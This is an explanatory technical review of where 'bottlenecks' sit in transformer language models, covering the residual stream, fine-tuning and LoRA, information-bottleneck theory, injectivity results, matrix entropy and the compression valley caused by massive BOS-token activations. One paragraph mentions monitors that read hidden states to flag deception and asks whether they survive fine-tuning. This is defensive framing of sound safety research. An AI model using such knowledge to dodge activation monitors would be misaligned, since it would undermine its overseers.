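# Where representational bottlenecks sit in fine-tuned transformer language models

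## Layers, hidden states and fine-tuning

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The text is turned into lists of numbers, which pass through a stack of layers that all have the same design, and the prediction comes out at the top. Researchers often report that, partway up the stack, information seems to narrow or the model's answer depends heavily on a few layers. They tend to call such a place a bottleneck, though the word covers several different measurements. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general text predictor into an assistant or a specialist, raises the question of whether it shifts these bottlenecks.

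### One sentence through a decoder

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The version in common use today differs in a few details. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain it in *Speech and Language Processing* using the unfinished sentence "Thanks for all the". A model trained on enough of Douglas Adams's writing should rank "fish" among the most likely next words.

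A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are items from a fixed, numbered vocabulary. In the textbook's example, the four words have the numbers 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. Each is a row number in the embedding matrix, a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row is a vector of *d* numbers, where *d* is the width of the model. The row for "thanks" is the same wherever "thanks" occurs, so word order has to be supplied separately. The simplest method adds a second vector that represents the position, but many newer models supply position inside the attention step instead.

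Many decoders also put a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which stands for no word, before the text. With it, the four-word example takes up five positions.

Then come the layers, each with two parts. The first is attention, which carries information from one position to another. An attention layer holds several attention heads working side by side. For the position of "the", a head computes a query vector, and it computes a key vector and a value vector for that position and every earlier one. The match between the query and each key sets how much of each value the head takes:

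$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Another matrix maps the result back to width *d*.

Jurafsky and Martin show what attention is for with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". Here "it" refers to the chicken, but it would refer to the road if "tired" were replaced with "wide". Attention can bring information about both nouns to the position of "it". But a decoder's attention doesn't cover later words, so the vector at "it" can't contain information about "tired" or "wide" and can at best represent both readings.

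The second part, the feed-forward network, processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to produce a longer one (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the 2017 model), applies a simple non-linear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to width *d*.

Neither part replaces the vector it started from. Each adds its output to it. If $x_i^l$ is the vector at position *i* after layer *l*, and LN is layer normalisation (a rescaling that keeps the numbers in a manageable range), one layer computes

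$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}\left(\text{LN}(x_{\le i}^{l-1})\right), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}\left(\text{LN}(x_i^{\text{mid}})\right)$$

After the last layer, the model normalises once more and multiplies the vector at the final position, the one for "the", by an unembedding matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the model picks "fish", the program appends it to the text and runs the computation again for the next token.

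### The residual stream

The vector that each position carries up the stack is a running sum, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made "residual stream" the usual name for it. In their vocabulary a component "reads from" the stream when it multiplies the current vector by a matrix, and "writes to" it when it adds its result. In a classical feed-forward network, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, each layer replaces the representation before it. A transformer keeps a tally:

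$$x_i^L = x_i^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left(\text{attention output}_i^l + \text{feed-forward output}_i^l\right)$$

Vectors must have the same length to be added, so Vaswani and colleagues gave the embeddings and every sub-layer the same output width, 512. In GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, the width is 12,288 at all 96 layers. Some networks, such as autoencoders, compress their input through a small middle layer, but no layer of a transformer is physically narrower than another. Any bottleneck at a particular depth must therefore lie in how the model uses its *d* numbers there. Finding it requires measurement, and the result depends on what is measured.

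Some components inside a layer are narrower than the residual stream. Each attention head in the 2017 transformer, for example, works with vectors of 64 numbers. But the stream bypasses the head at full width, and the layer adds the head's output to it.

Elhage and colleagues use "bottleneck activations" in a different sense, to describe a residual stream that has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. A feed-forward network typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below therefore contain a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the layers above contain as many again. The stream is also crowded at layers 20 and 30, so this kind of bottleneck is not specific to one layer.

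A running sum makes it easy to keep information across layers but doesn't guarantee that the information survives. As Elhage and colleagues put it, what a layer writes persists unless another layer deletes it. If layer 3 adds a vector, layer 9 can delete it by adding its negative, so whether a given model keeps the information is an empirical question. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that the additive structure ensures that information survives from layer to layer.

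Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, rearrange the sum to separate the contribution of each attention head and feed-forward network to the score of a token such as "fish". Researchers can then see which components pushed the score up directly. A head in layer 2 also affects the score indirectly by changing the input to every later layer, but that effect is counted in the later layers' contributions.

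The equations above normalise a copy of the vector before each part, which leaves the stream unchanged. The 2017 transformer design normalises after each addition, which rescales the stream at every step, so the plain sum no longer holds exactly. BERT, the model used in much of the early research on layers, also normalises after each addition.

### Hidden states and depth

A hidden state is the vector that the model holds for one token position after a given layer. It is the residual stream at that point, and *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses the two terms interchangeably. Five tokens in a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 produce 160 hidden states, or 655,360 numbers. Every study has to reduce this data, usually starting by choosing which token positions to use.

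In a decoder, the choice of position matters a good deal because only the last position has access to the whole text. The BOS token comes first and can attend only to itself, so its hidden state at any given layer is the same whatever text follows. Every later position can still attend to it, and anyone who computes a statistic over all positions must decide whether to include it.

Unlike a decoder, an encoder lets every position attend to the whole input, including later tokens. BERT, the best-known example, was trained to recover hidden words from the context on both sides. Encoders produce vectors for other uses, often classification, and do not generate text. The 2017 translation model joined an encoder to a decoder. GPT, Claude and Llama use only the decoder, so they are called "decoder-only". A result about a decoder's last token has no exact counterpart in an encoder, where every position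 can attend to the whole sentence.

Layer numbers are hard to compare across models because one model may have 12 layers and another 96. Researchers therefore often use relative depth, the layer number divided by the total number of layers, which runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. Layer 9 of 12 and layer 72 of 96 both have a relative depth of 0.75. This convention lets researchers plot different models on a common axis, but it assumes that models with different numbers of layers do similar things at similar relative depths, which may be false. Some authors also number the embeddings as layer 0, while others start with the first layer as 0. This difference shifts a result by about 0.08 in a 12-layer model and about 0.01 in a 96-layer one.

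Because all hidden states have the same width, a tool made for one layer can be applied to any other. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) converts a hidden state from any layer into vocabulary scores as though it came from the last layer. This calculation is always possible, but the scores may not be meaningful at an early layer such as layer 3.

### How training changes a model

Training sets the weights, which are the adjustable numbers in the layers' matrices. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) divide the training of a language model into three stages. Pre-training is the first and by far the largest. The model predicts each next token in a huge body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. Predicting the end of "The square root of 4 is" takes some arithmetic, and other sentences require facts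 or grammar, so the weights come to encode these as well as spelling.

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, continues with examples that pair an input with a target output. When the inputs are instructions and questions, people call it instruction tuning. They may also be articles with their summaries, or plain questions with matching database queries. The sum that SFT tries to make as large as possible has a familiar look:

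$$\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Fine-tuning trains the model to make the target's next token more probable, given the input *x* and the target so far. This is the same task as pre-training, but on a much smaller and more selective dataset.

Preference optimisation makes up much of the third stage, which the textbook calls alignment. It trains the model on judgements of which answers are better, without requiring an ideal answer. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) scores answers the model generates, usually with a second model trained on human comparisons, and makes high-scoring answers more probable. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, without a scoring model. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) generates several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. These scores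 often come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical result is correct, so the term "preference" applies only loosely. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) needs only a good or bad label for each answer, not a comparison between answers.

Developers usually apply these methods to a model that has already gone through SFT. The "base" model in a study of preference optimisation may therefore already be fine-tuned, in which case the results cover only the final stage of fine-tuning.

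SFT and preference optimisation are choices about what to train on. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a choice about which numbers may move, and it combines with either. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave an original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and train a small addition to it:

$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

The matrix *A* reduces the input to *r* numbers, and *B* expands them again. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a typical setting, with *r* = 8 for a matrix 4,096 wide. The addition then has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 trainable numbers, 1/256 of the almost 16.8 million in the full matrix. Training starts with *B* at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. After training, one can merge the product *BA* into $W_0$, and later subtract it to recover the original matrix.

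For any input, the term *BAx* is a linear combination of the eight columns of *B*. LoRA's effect on the hidden states is not limited to eight directions, because the altered output passes through attention and non-linear functions, other matrices have their own low-rank updates, and the changes compound from layer to layer.

### Setting a tuned model beside its base

Full fine-tuning changes the pre-trained weights from $\Phi_0$ to $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$, in the notation of Hu and colleagues, where $\Delta\Phi$ has as many parameters as $\Phi_0$. Merging a LoRA update into the pre-trained weights gives a model of the same form. Both methods keep the number of layers and the width the same, so researchers can give the original and fine-tuned models the same text and subtract one hidden state from the other at each layer and position.

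Subtracting one model's hidden states from another's is meaningful only if the two models use roughly the same coordinates, which equal shape does not ensure. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the entire residual stream, and all the matrices that interact with it, without changing what the model does. Two models trained from different random starting points may therefore use quite different coordinates for the same information, which would make the difference between their hidden states nearly meaningless. A tuned model inherits its coordinates from its base, so the two should roughly match, particularly after light tuning, but this is not guaranteed. Some similarity measures are designed to ignore rotations for this reason.

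The layer whose hidden states differ most between the original and fine-tuned models need not be the layer that training changed most, because a change in one layer can affect the hidden states of all later layers. If tuning altered only layer 5, the hidden states would be identical up to layer 4 and could differ at every layer from 5 on, including layers whose weights did not change. Both models also need to receive exactly the same input tokens. Chat models usually expect special markers around the user's words, and if only the tuned model receives them, the comparison will include the effect of the markers along with that of the training.

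### Why anyone wants to know where

The most immediate reason to locate a bottleneck is to reduce the cost of training. Training needs extra memory for every weight that may change, so freezing part of a model saves money. If all the trainable layers are near the top, backpropagation can also skip the layers below them. Hu and colleagues mention a baseline that updates only the last two layers of GPT-2, and LoRA can likewise be applied to any subset of the weight matrices. Choosing the last two layers is a rule of thumb. Someone who knew at what depth a task is settled could make a better-informed choice, and could also freeze the layers that hold abilities worth protecting.

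Safety work gives other reasons to study how hidden states differ across layers and change with fine-tuning. A monitor might read hidden states while a model runs and flag those that resemble hidden states from earlier examples of deception or harmful requests. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the residual stream as the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions, which makes it the natural place to monitor. The designer still has to choose a layer and consider whether a monitor built on the base model will keep working after the next round of fine-tuning.

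Editing means deliberately changing the model at a particular point, either by adding a vector to its hidden states as it runs or by rewriting some of its weights. Editing has a stricter requirement than monitoring, because the output must depend on what is changed. Information can be readable from the hidden states at a layer even if nothing later in the model uses it, in which case a monitor would work there but editing that information would not affect the output.

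## What "bottleneck" can mean inside a transformer

Neural network researchers borrowed the term "bottleneck" from information theory, where it has an exact definition. That definition does not identify any particular layer of a trained transformer as the bottleneck. Researchers who report one at some depth have measured something else, and there are at least four possibilities.

### The information bottleneck

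In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) asked how to compress a signal while keeping what matters about it. One of their examples is speech. A transcript takes far fewer bits than a recording and keeps the words, but it loses the voice. It is a good summary for finding out what was said but a bad one for identifying the speaker. The quality of a summary therefore depends on which second variable it should help predict.

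They measured both size and usefulness by mutual information. For two variables *X* and *Y*,

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = H(X) - H(X|Y)$$

The entropy $H(X)$ is the average number of bits needed to specify *X*, and $H(X|Y)$ is the average number still needed once *Y* is known. If *X* is one of 4,096 equally likely patterns, $H(X)$ is 12 bits. If *Y* indicates only which half of the list the pattern is in, 11 bits remain, and the mutual information is 1 bit.

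Now let *T* be a compressed version of *X*. The information bottleneck method looks for the *T* that minimises

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

$I(X;T)$ is the number of bits *T* keeps about the signal *X*, and $I(T;Y)$ is the number it keeps about the target *Y*. The parameter *β* sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. At *β* = 0 the best *T* maps every signal to a single point, and as *β* approaches infinity, it keeps increasingly fine detail. The "bottleneck" is the limited set of codewords through which information about *Y* has to pass, and the formula does not involve layers or depth.

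### The argument for a narrowest layer

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, brought the idea to neural networks by treating each whole layer as one variable $T_l$. From there it is a short step to an argument that every trained network, transformers included, has a bottleneck layer:

1. The layers form a chain, in which each layer depends on the input only through the layer before it.
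2. Information about the input cannot grow along such a chain.
3. Training discards information that the task does not need.
4. So some layer is the narrowest, holding little more about the input than the task requires.

The claim that information cannot grow is a theorem, the data processing inequality. For any two successive layers *l* and *l* + 1 it reads

$$I(X;T_{l+1}) \le I(X;T_l) \le H(X)$$

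If a blur has erased the number plate from a photograph, no later processing of that photograph can bring it back.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's test problem illustrates what a layer might discard. The input was one of 4,096 patterns, or 12 bits, and the network had to predict one of two labels. The labelling rule ignored rotations, so the patterns fell into 64 groups, and the label depended only on the group. A layer that kept only the group would hold at most 6 of the 12 bits and still have all the information needed to predict the label.

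Even if every premise holds, the argument only places the narrowest point at the last layer, perhaps tied with some earlier ones, because mutual information about the input can never rise from one layer to the next. Researchers report a different sort of pattern in transformers, where information narrows at a middle layer and then widens again. Under those premises, such a layer can't be a bottleneck in mutual information about the input, because the widening would violate the inequality. The premises also have problems.

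### A single position is not a chain

The chain does hold for a decoder's complete set of hidden states. Layer 9 gets all its information about the input from layer 8's hidden states at all positions. The residual connection doesn't break the chain, because whatever it carries past a layer is already part of the hidden state.

The chain does not hold for a single token position. In "Thanks for all the", the vector at the last position starts as the embedding of "the" and contains no information about "Thanks". Attention then brings in information from the earlier words, so information about the input increases at this position, which the chain would not allow.

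The data processing inequality does not apply to averages over positions either, because the average hidden state at layer 9 depends on the individual states at layer 8, not just on their average. Since most studies reduce their data to one position or to an average, the inequality seldom constrains the curves they plot.

### The dispute over compression

The idea that training discards information has been disputed. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks, typically with layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons, using the tanh function, which maps every value to between −1 and 1. They reported that the layers gained information about the label during a short fitting phase, then lost information about the input during a much longer compression phase. They attributed this loss to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each update from a small sample of the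 data, and thought the loss largely explained why deep networks do not overfit.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) concluded in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* that none of these claims holds in general. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the compression phase disappeared. Where compression did occur, they could reproduce it with full-batch gradient descent, which has no sampling noise because it uses all the data at every step.

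According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), the reply included the sentence "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and an example of a ReLU network that did show both phases. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, then partly supported both sides. With adaptive estimators, they found compression without saturating functions like tanh, but the amount varied widely between random initialisations, and only compression in the last layer correlated with better generalisation.

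Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) showed in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the problem was the quantity itself. In a network with no internal randomness and an activation function like tanh, the mutual information $I(X;T)$ between input and activations cannot fall during training. If the input is continuous, $I(X;T)$ is infinite. If the input comes from a finite list, different inputs give different activations for practically all weights. A difference in the tenth decimal place is enough to make two inputs perfectly distinguishable, so $I(X;T)$ equals the input entropy $H(X)$ throughout training.

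Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each neuron's range into 30 intervals, or bins, and recorded only which bin each activation fell into. Inputs that landed in the same bins became indistinguishable. Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the calculation on the same network with various bin sizes. As the bins shrank, the plotted curves converged on the full 12 bits, so the amount of "compression" depended on the width of the bins.

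Binning did track a real effect, though, which was the clustering of activations for inputs of the same class. Goldfeld and colleagues added a little noise to every hidden neuron, which makes mutual information finite and sensitive to the weights, and found that it fell as these clusters formed. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes this noise, which was part of the network, from the binning or noise in earlier work, which was only part of the measurement. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) likewise attributes the compression in tanh networks to injected randomness.

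Good performance did not depend on the clustering either. In the noisy tanh network, Goldfeld and colleagues added a penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal, so they barely stretched or shrank their inputs. Compression almost disappeared, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the penalty.

None of these experiments used a language model, and the methods would not transfer easily. Goldfeld and colleagues found that, in a somewhat larger network that classified images of digits, sorting each neuron's activation into just two bins still left nearly all of 10,000 images distinguishable. The estimate would presumably saturate in the same way for a hidden state with thousands of numbers.

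### Do language models discard their input?

In theory, different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token in a decoder, as Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. An injective function never sends two different inputs to the same output.

The proof starts with any two prompts, *s* and *s′*, and considers the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the model's weights *θ*:

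$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

The standard components of a transformer are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so the difference between two prompts' last-position states is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution has no chance of hitting. One choice of weights that gives the prompts different states is enough to rule out the first case. If the prompts first differ at position 3, for example, one can set an attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to position 3, which makes the states differ. Randomly initialised weights therefore give the two prompts different states with probability one. A gradient descent step can stretch and bend the space of weights but cannot flatten a region with volume into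 a set of measure zero, so training does not make the states identical either.

The theorem holds for any choice of training batches, so it also covers supervised fine-tuning that updates all the weights. As stated, it does not cover LoRA, because it assumes that every weight is initialized at random from a continuous distribution, and LoRA initializes the matrix *B* to zero.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions among 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, at the layers of several models and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of last-token states was 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 halfway up and 0.620 at the last layer, against a collision threshold of 0.000001. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found the same growth in Llama and Qwen models and traced it to the vectors getting longer with depth. After he rescaled for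 length, the separation was roughly level across layers, so the growing distances don't show that deeper layers separate prompts better.

In this idealised setting, the last token's hidden state determines the whole prompt at every layer after the embeddings, so its mutual information with the prompt stays constant at $H(X)$ across those layers.

The theorem is about real numbers, but models run on rounded ones, which limits what it guarantees in practice. A prompt of 4,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 can take about 68,000 bits to specify, while a hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold only 65,536. On an actual computer, some prompts of that length must therefore share a last-token state. Most of them would be gibberish, and sampling ordinary text would be unlikely to turn up a collision. Von Strauss saw no collisions with activations rounded to 8 bits and a small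 number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues saw none in models whose weights they had stored at 4 bits, but this is a milder test because it does not round the hidden states directly.

The word "invertible" in their title also needs qualifying, because their algorithm, SIPIT, uses the hidden states at *all* positions of one layer to recover a prompt. It tries vocabulary tokens at the first position until the computed state matches the observed one, fixes that token and moves on to the next position, so it only has to identify one new token from each state. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, in about 28 seconds per prompt. Recovery from the last token's state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

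In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) tried to recover text from that single vector and mostly failed. He froze a model and trained a second transformer to reconstruct the text from the last token's final-layer state. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the decoder recovered 34.8% of the tokens in 16-token passages, 11.2% in 64-token passages and 5.3% in 512-token passages. For smaller transformers, recovery on 512-token passages was 5.0% after language-model training and 4.7% with random weights.

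A small transformer that Badger trained to reproduce its own input reached 95.4% on 256-token passages, so the size of the vector is not the obstacle. His explanation is that predicting the next token usually takes only a few earlier ones, so training does little to make the model keep the rest in a retrievable form. A better decoder might recover more, and he measured only the final layer, so the result doesn't show that information is lost at any particular layer.

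A file's checksum is a fair comparison, since it identifies the file uniquely for practical purposes, but nobody can read the file from it. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. That is correct in the idealised model, but it also means that the presence of information barely distinguishes one layer from another.

### Four senses that a measurement can test

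Mutual information does not change under invertible transformations, so a layer can rotate, stretch or nearly flatten the hidden states without affecting it, as long as the operation could be undone with perfect precision. Transformer layers differ from one another in exactly these ways. A useful claim about a bottleneck therefore has to be about how a layer arranges information or how the rest of the model uses it, and it has to specify how the bottleneck was measured. Most claims in the transformer literature use "bottleneck" in one of four senses.

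A bottleneck can mean that a few directions account for most of the variation in a layer's hidden states. Matrix-based entropy measures this from a matrix of stacked hidden states. Suppose a layer multiplies one coordinate by 1,000. This step is reversible, so it loses no information, but most of the variation now lies along one direction. If a later layer shrinks the coordinate again, the variation spreads across more directions. A transformer can therefore have a bottleneck of this kind in its middle layers without violating the data processing inequality.

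A bottleneck can mean a layer that **a limited decoder reads poorly**. To test for one, researchers pick a property, a type of decoder (often a linear classifier) and a set of training examples, then check whether the decoder does worse at this layer than at its neighbours. The information such a decoder can extract is called usable information, and unlike mutual information, it can grow with computation. For example, a linear classifier can't tell from a string of bits whether the number of ones is even, but it can easily do so if a layer computes the answer and writes it to one coordinate. The result also depends on the text. Badger's decoder recovered 40.2% of tokens from the BERT encoder's output for 16-token passages of general web text and 72.3% for mathematical passages of the same length.

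"Bottleneck" can mean an abrupt drop in similarity between one layer's hidden states and the next layer's, measured on the same inputs with a score such as CKA. The drop marks a boundary, but "bottleneck" is a poor name for it because nothing has to narrow there. The model may have reorganised its hidden states without losing information. The same method can compare a base model with its fine-tuned version layer by layer, and a drop then shows where fine-tuning has changed the hidden states most sharply.

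A bottleneck can mean a place with a **concentrated causal effect**, where replacing part of the hidden states changes the output much more than it does elsewhere. Activation patching tests for this by making the replacement during a run and measuring how far the output moves. Layers can differ only when the replacement is partial, for example at one position or along one direction. If one replaces the states at every position of a layer with those from another prompt of the same length, everything above that layer computes exactly what it would have computed for the other prompt, so the output switches completely whichever layer one chooses.

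| Sense | What one measures | What would refute a claim about a given depth |
|---|---|---|
| Few dominant directions | How evenly the variation in a matrix of hidden states spreads over its directions | The spread is no narrower there than at neighbouring layers, or the narrowing disappears when one leaves out a single extreme token |
| Poor readability | How accurately a specified decoder recovers a specified property | The same type of decoder, properly trained, does as well there as at neighbouring layers |
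| Abrupt change in similarity | A similarity score between adjacent layers, or between base and tuned models at one layer | The score changes no faster there than elsewhere, or the drop appears under only one similarity measure |
| Concentrated causal effect | The change in output after a partial replacement of hidden states | Replacements of the same kind at other depths change the output as much, or the replacement there has little effect |

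Evidence that a layer is a bottleneck in one sense doesn't show that it is a bottleneck in another. A layer may have very few dominant directions because one coordinate is enormous, yet a linear classifier can still easily read a sentence's sentiment from the small coordinates. A classifier may also succeed at a layer where replacing the relevant direction leaves the model's output unchanged.

### The softmax bottleneck and the rank of LoRA

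Two other narrow things in language models have similar names and belong to neither the information bottleneck nor these four senses.

The softmax bottleneck is at the output. In a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000, the unembedding matrix produces 128,000 scores from a vector of 4,096 numbers. A table of these scores for any number of contexts has a rank of at most 4,096, so the model can't produce some combinations of next-word probabilities, whatever its hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues mention this as a limit on the distributions a language model can reach. It is compatible with their theorem, which concerns whether the hidden state identifies the prompt. The limit follows from the shape of the unembedding matrix, so it is always at the output, and fine-tuning that doesn't change the width or vocabulary leaves it in place.

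LoRA's low rank applies to the change in weights. With *r* = 8, the product *BA* has a rank of at most 8, but the sum $W_0 + BA$ generally has about the same rank as $W_0$, so the hidden states can keep all the directions they had. They may still use fewer of those directions after LoRA training, but this has to be measured and can't be inferred from *r*.

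## Where representations are compressed

Measuring whether a few directions dominate a layer requires choosing which hidden states to stack into a matrix. A token-level matrix has one row for each token of a single text, so a 100-token prompt in a model of width 4,096 gives a 100 × 4,096 matrix at every layer. A dataset-level matrix has one row for each text, usually the last token's hidden state or an average over positions, and may have thousands of rows. Researchers using token-level matrices have concluded that middle layers compress text, while others using dataset-level matrices have concluded nearly the opposite.

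### Counting directions

Every matrix *X* has a list of singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions. The square of a singular value is the part of the rows' total squared length that lies along its direction. Dividing each square by the total gives shares that add up to 1, and matrix-based entropy is the entropy of those shares:

$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

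Effective rank is $e^{H}$, where $H$ is the entropy in nats (natural logarithms). If the rows spread evenly over *k* directions, the entropy is log *k* and the effective rank is *k*, so rows that all point the same way have an entropy of 0 and an effective rank of 1. The entropy for a text of 100 tokens can't exceed log 100, or about 4.6 nats, however wide the model is. Many studies therefore divide the entropy by its maximum, which gives a normalised entropy between 0 and 1.

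Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the cloud of hidden states, which may be curved. Points on a circle have an effective rank of 2, because a circle spans a plane, but an intrinsic dimension of 1, because an angle is enough to locate each one. Estimators use the distances between neighbouring points. Doubling the radius around a point takes in twice as many neighbours on a line, four times as many on a surface, and $2^D$ times as many in *D* dimensions.

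Outliers can affect entropy much more than they affect estimators based on neighbour distances. Entropy weights each row by its squared length, so one enormous row can dominate the result. Neighbour-distance estimators give every point about equal weight, so one distant point among thousands hardly changes the estimate.

### The compression valley

In many decoders, token-level entropy falls steeply after the first few layers and recovers near the final layers. Skean and colleagues first reported this pattern, now called the compression valley, in 2025. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traced it to the BOS token.

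They ran the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset, through six decoders (Pythia 410M and 6.9B, LLaMA3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B). At each layer they recorded the entropy and the norm (length) of the hidden state of the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. The BOS norm jumps by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically somewhere in layers 0 to 5, and the entropy collapses at the same layer. The layer-to-layer changes in the two quantities correlate at r = −0.9 ± 0.18, where ± gives the standard deviation across models. LLaMA3 8B is an outlier because its BOS norm is already very large at almost every layer, which leaves little change to correlate.

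Code, web prose and competition mathematics gave much the same curves, and so did a single GSM8K problem in models of 70 to 120 billion parameters. In Pythia 410M, the jump comes at layer 5 regardless of the prompt, because the BOS hidden state doesn't depend on the text that follows.

The jump is an example of a massive activation. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the term for a coordinate whose absolute value is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median coordinate of the same hidden state. A few such coordinates account for nearly all of the length of the BOS token's hidden state.

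Massive activations tend to come with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention but contribute little. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, even when nothing in the text is relevant to that head. If it puts most of its weight on BOS, whose value vector is close to zero, it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Following Gu and colleagues (2025), Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues count a head as having a BOS sink if BOS receives at least 0.3 of its attention on average. The share of heads with such a sink rises to nearly 100% in the middle layers of some models. Its correlation with the BOS norm is weaker, at 0.58 ± 0.25.

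### Why one large token is enough

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also proved that a massive activation must lower the entropy. Let $M = \lVert x_0 \rVert^2$ be the squared norm of the BOS state, and let *R* be the sum of the squared norms of all the other tokens. Let $\theta_i$ be the angle between token *i* and BOS, and define an alignment term

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i \neq 0} \lVert x_i \rVert^2 \cos^2\theta_i$$

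which is 0 if every other token is perpendicular to BOS and 1 if they all lie along its direction. Their Theorem 1 is

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

The largest squared singular value is the largest total squared length that the rows' projections can have along any single direction, so it is at least their total along the direction of BOS. That total is *M* from BOS plus $\alpha R$ from the other tokens.

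With $c = M/R$, the top direction's share of the total is then at least $p = (c+\alpha)/(c+1)$. The entropy is highest when the remainder spreads evenly over the other *r* − 1 directions, where *r* is the rank of the matrix, and this gives the bound

$$H(X) \le -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p) + (1-p)\log(r-1)$$

As *c* grows, *p* approaches 1 and the bound approaches 0. In Pythia 410M, the bound is loose in the early layers but almost exact in the middle ones. Dropping the alignment term barely loosens the bound in the middle layers, so the size of the BOS token's representation explains nearly all of the effect.

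A small example shows how little this requires of the other tokens. Take 99 tokens of norm 1 and a BOS token of norm 100, all perpendicular to one another. The squared singular values are 10,000 and ninety-nine 1s, so BOS accounts for 10,000/10,099, or 99.0%, of the total. The entropy is

$$0.990 \times 0.0099 + 0.0098 \times 9.22 \approx 0.10 \text{ nats}$$

against a maximum of 4.6, and the effective rank is about 1.1. By this measure the layer has almost collapsed to a line. Take BOS out, and the remaining 99 tokens have an entropy of log 99, the highest that 99 tokens can have. They aren't compressed at all.

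A BOS norm of 100 is also modest. At a norm of 1,000, the lower end of the jumps in the six models, the same 99 tokens would give an entropy of about 0.0015 nats.

### Removing the massive activation

The theorem proves only that a massive token forces the entropy down. The other tokens might also be concentrated in a few directions, and the entropy would look the same. Removing the massive activation and checking whether the entropy valley remains can distinguish the two possibilities.

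Feed-forward networks in the early layers produce the massive activation. In LLaMA3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed only the first layer's feed-forward contribution to BOS. The BOS norm stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' norms, the entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of heads with a BOS sink fell from 85–100% to zero. They report these entropies in bits, but the figures are probably normalised entropies, which have no unit, because the main plot shows normalised entropy and the 100-token example, at 0.10 out of 4.6, also comes to 0.02.

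This is fairly good evidence that BOS alone caused the valley in LLaMA3 8B. But Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in several stages, and the valley disappeared only when the ablation covered every stage. In some models the sinks persisted after the entropy had recovered, so massive activations are less tightly linked to sinks than to entropy.

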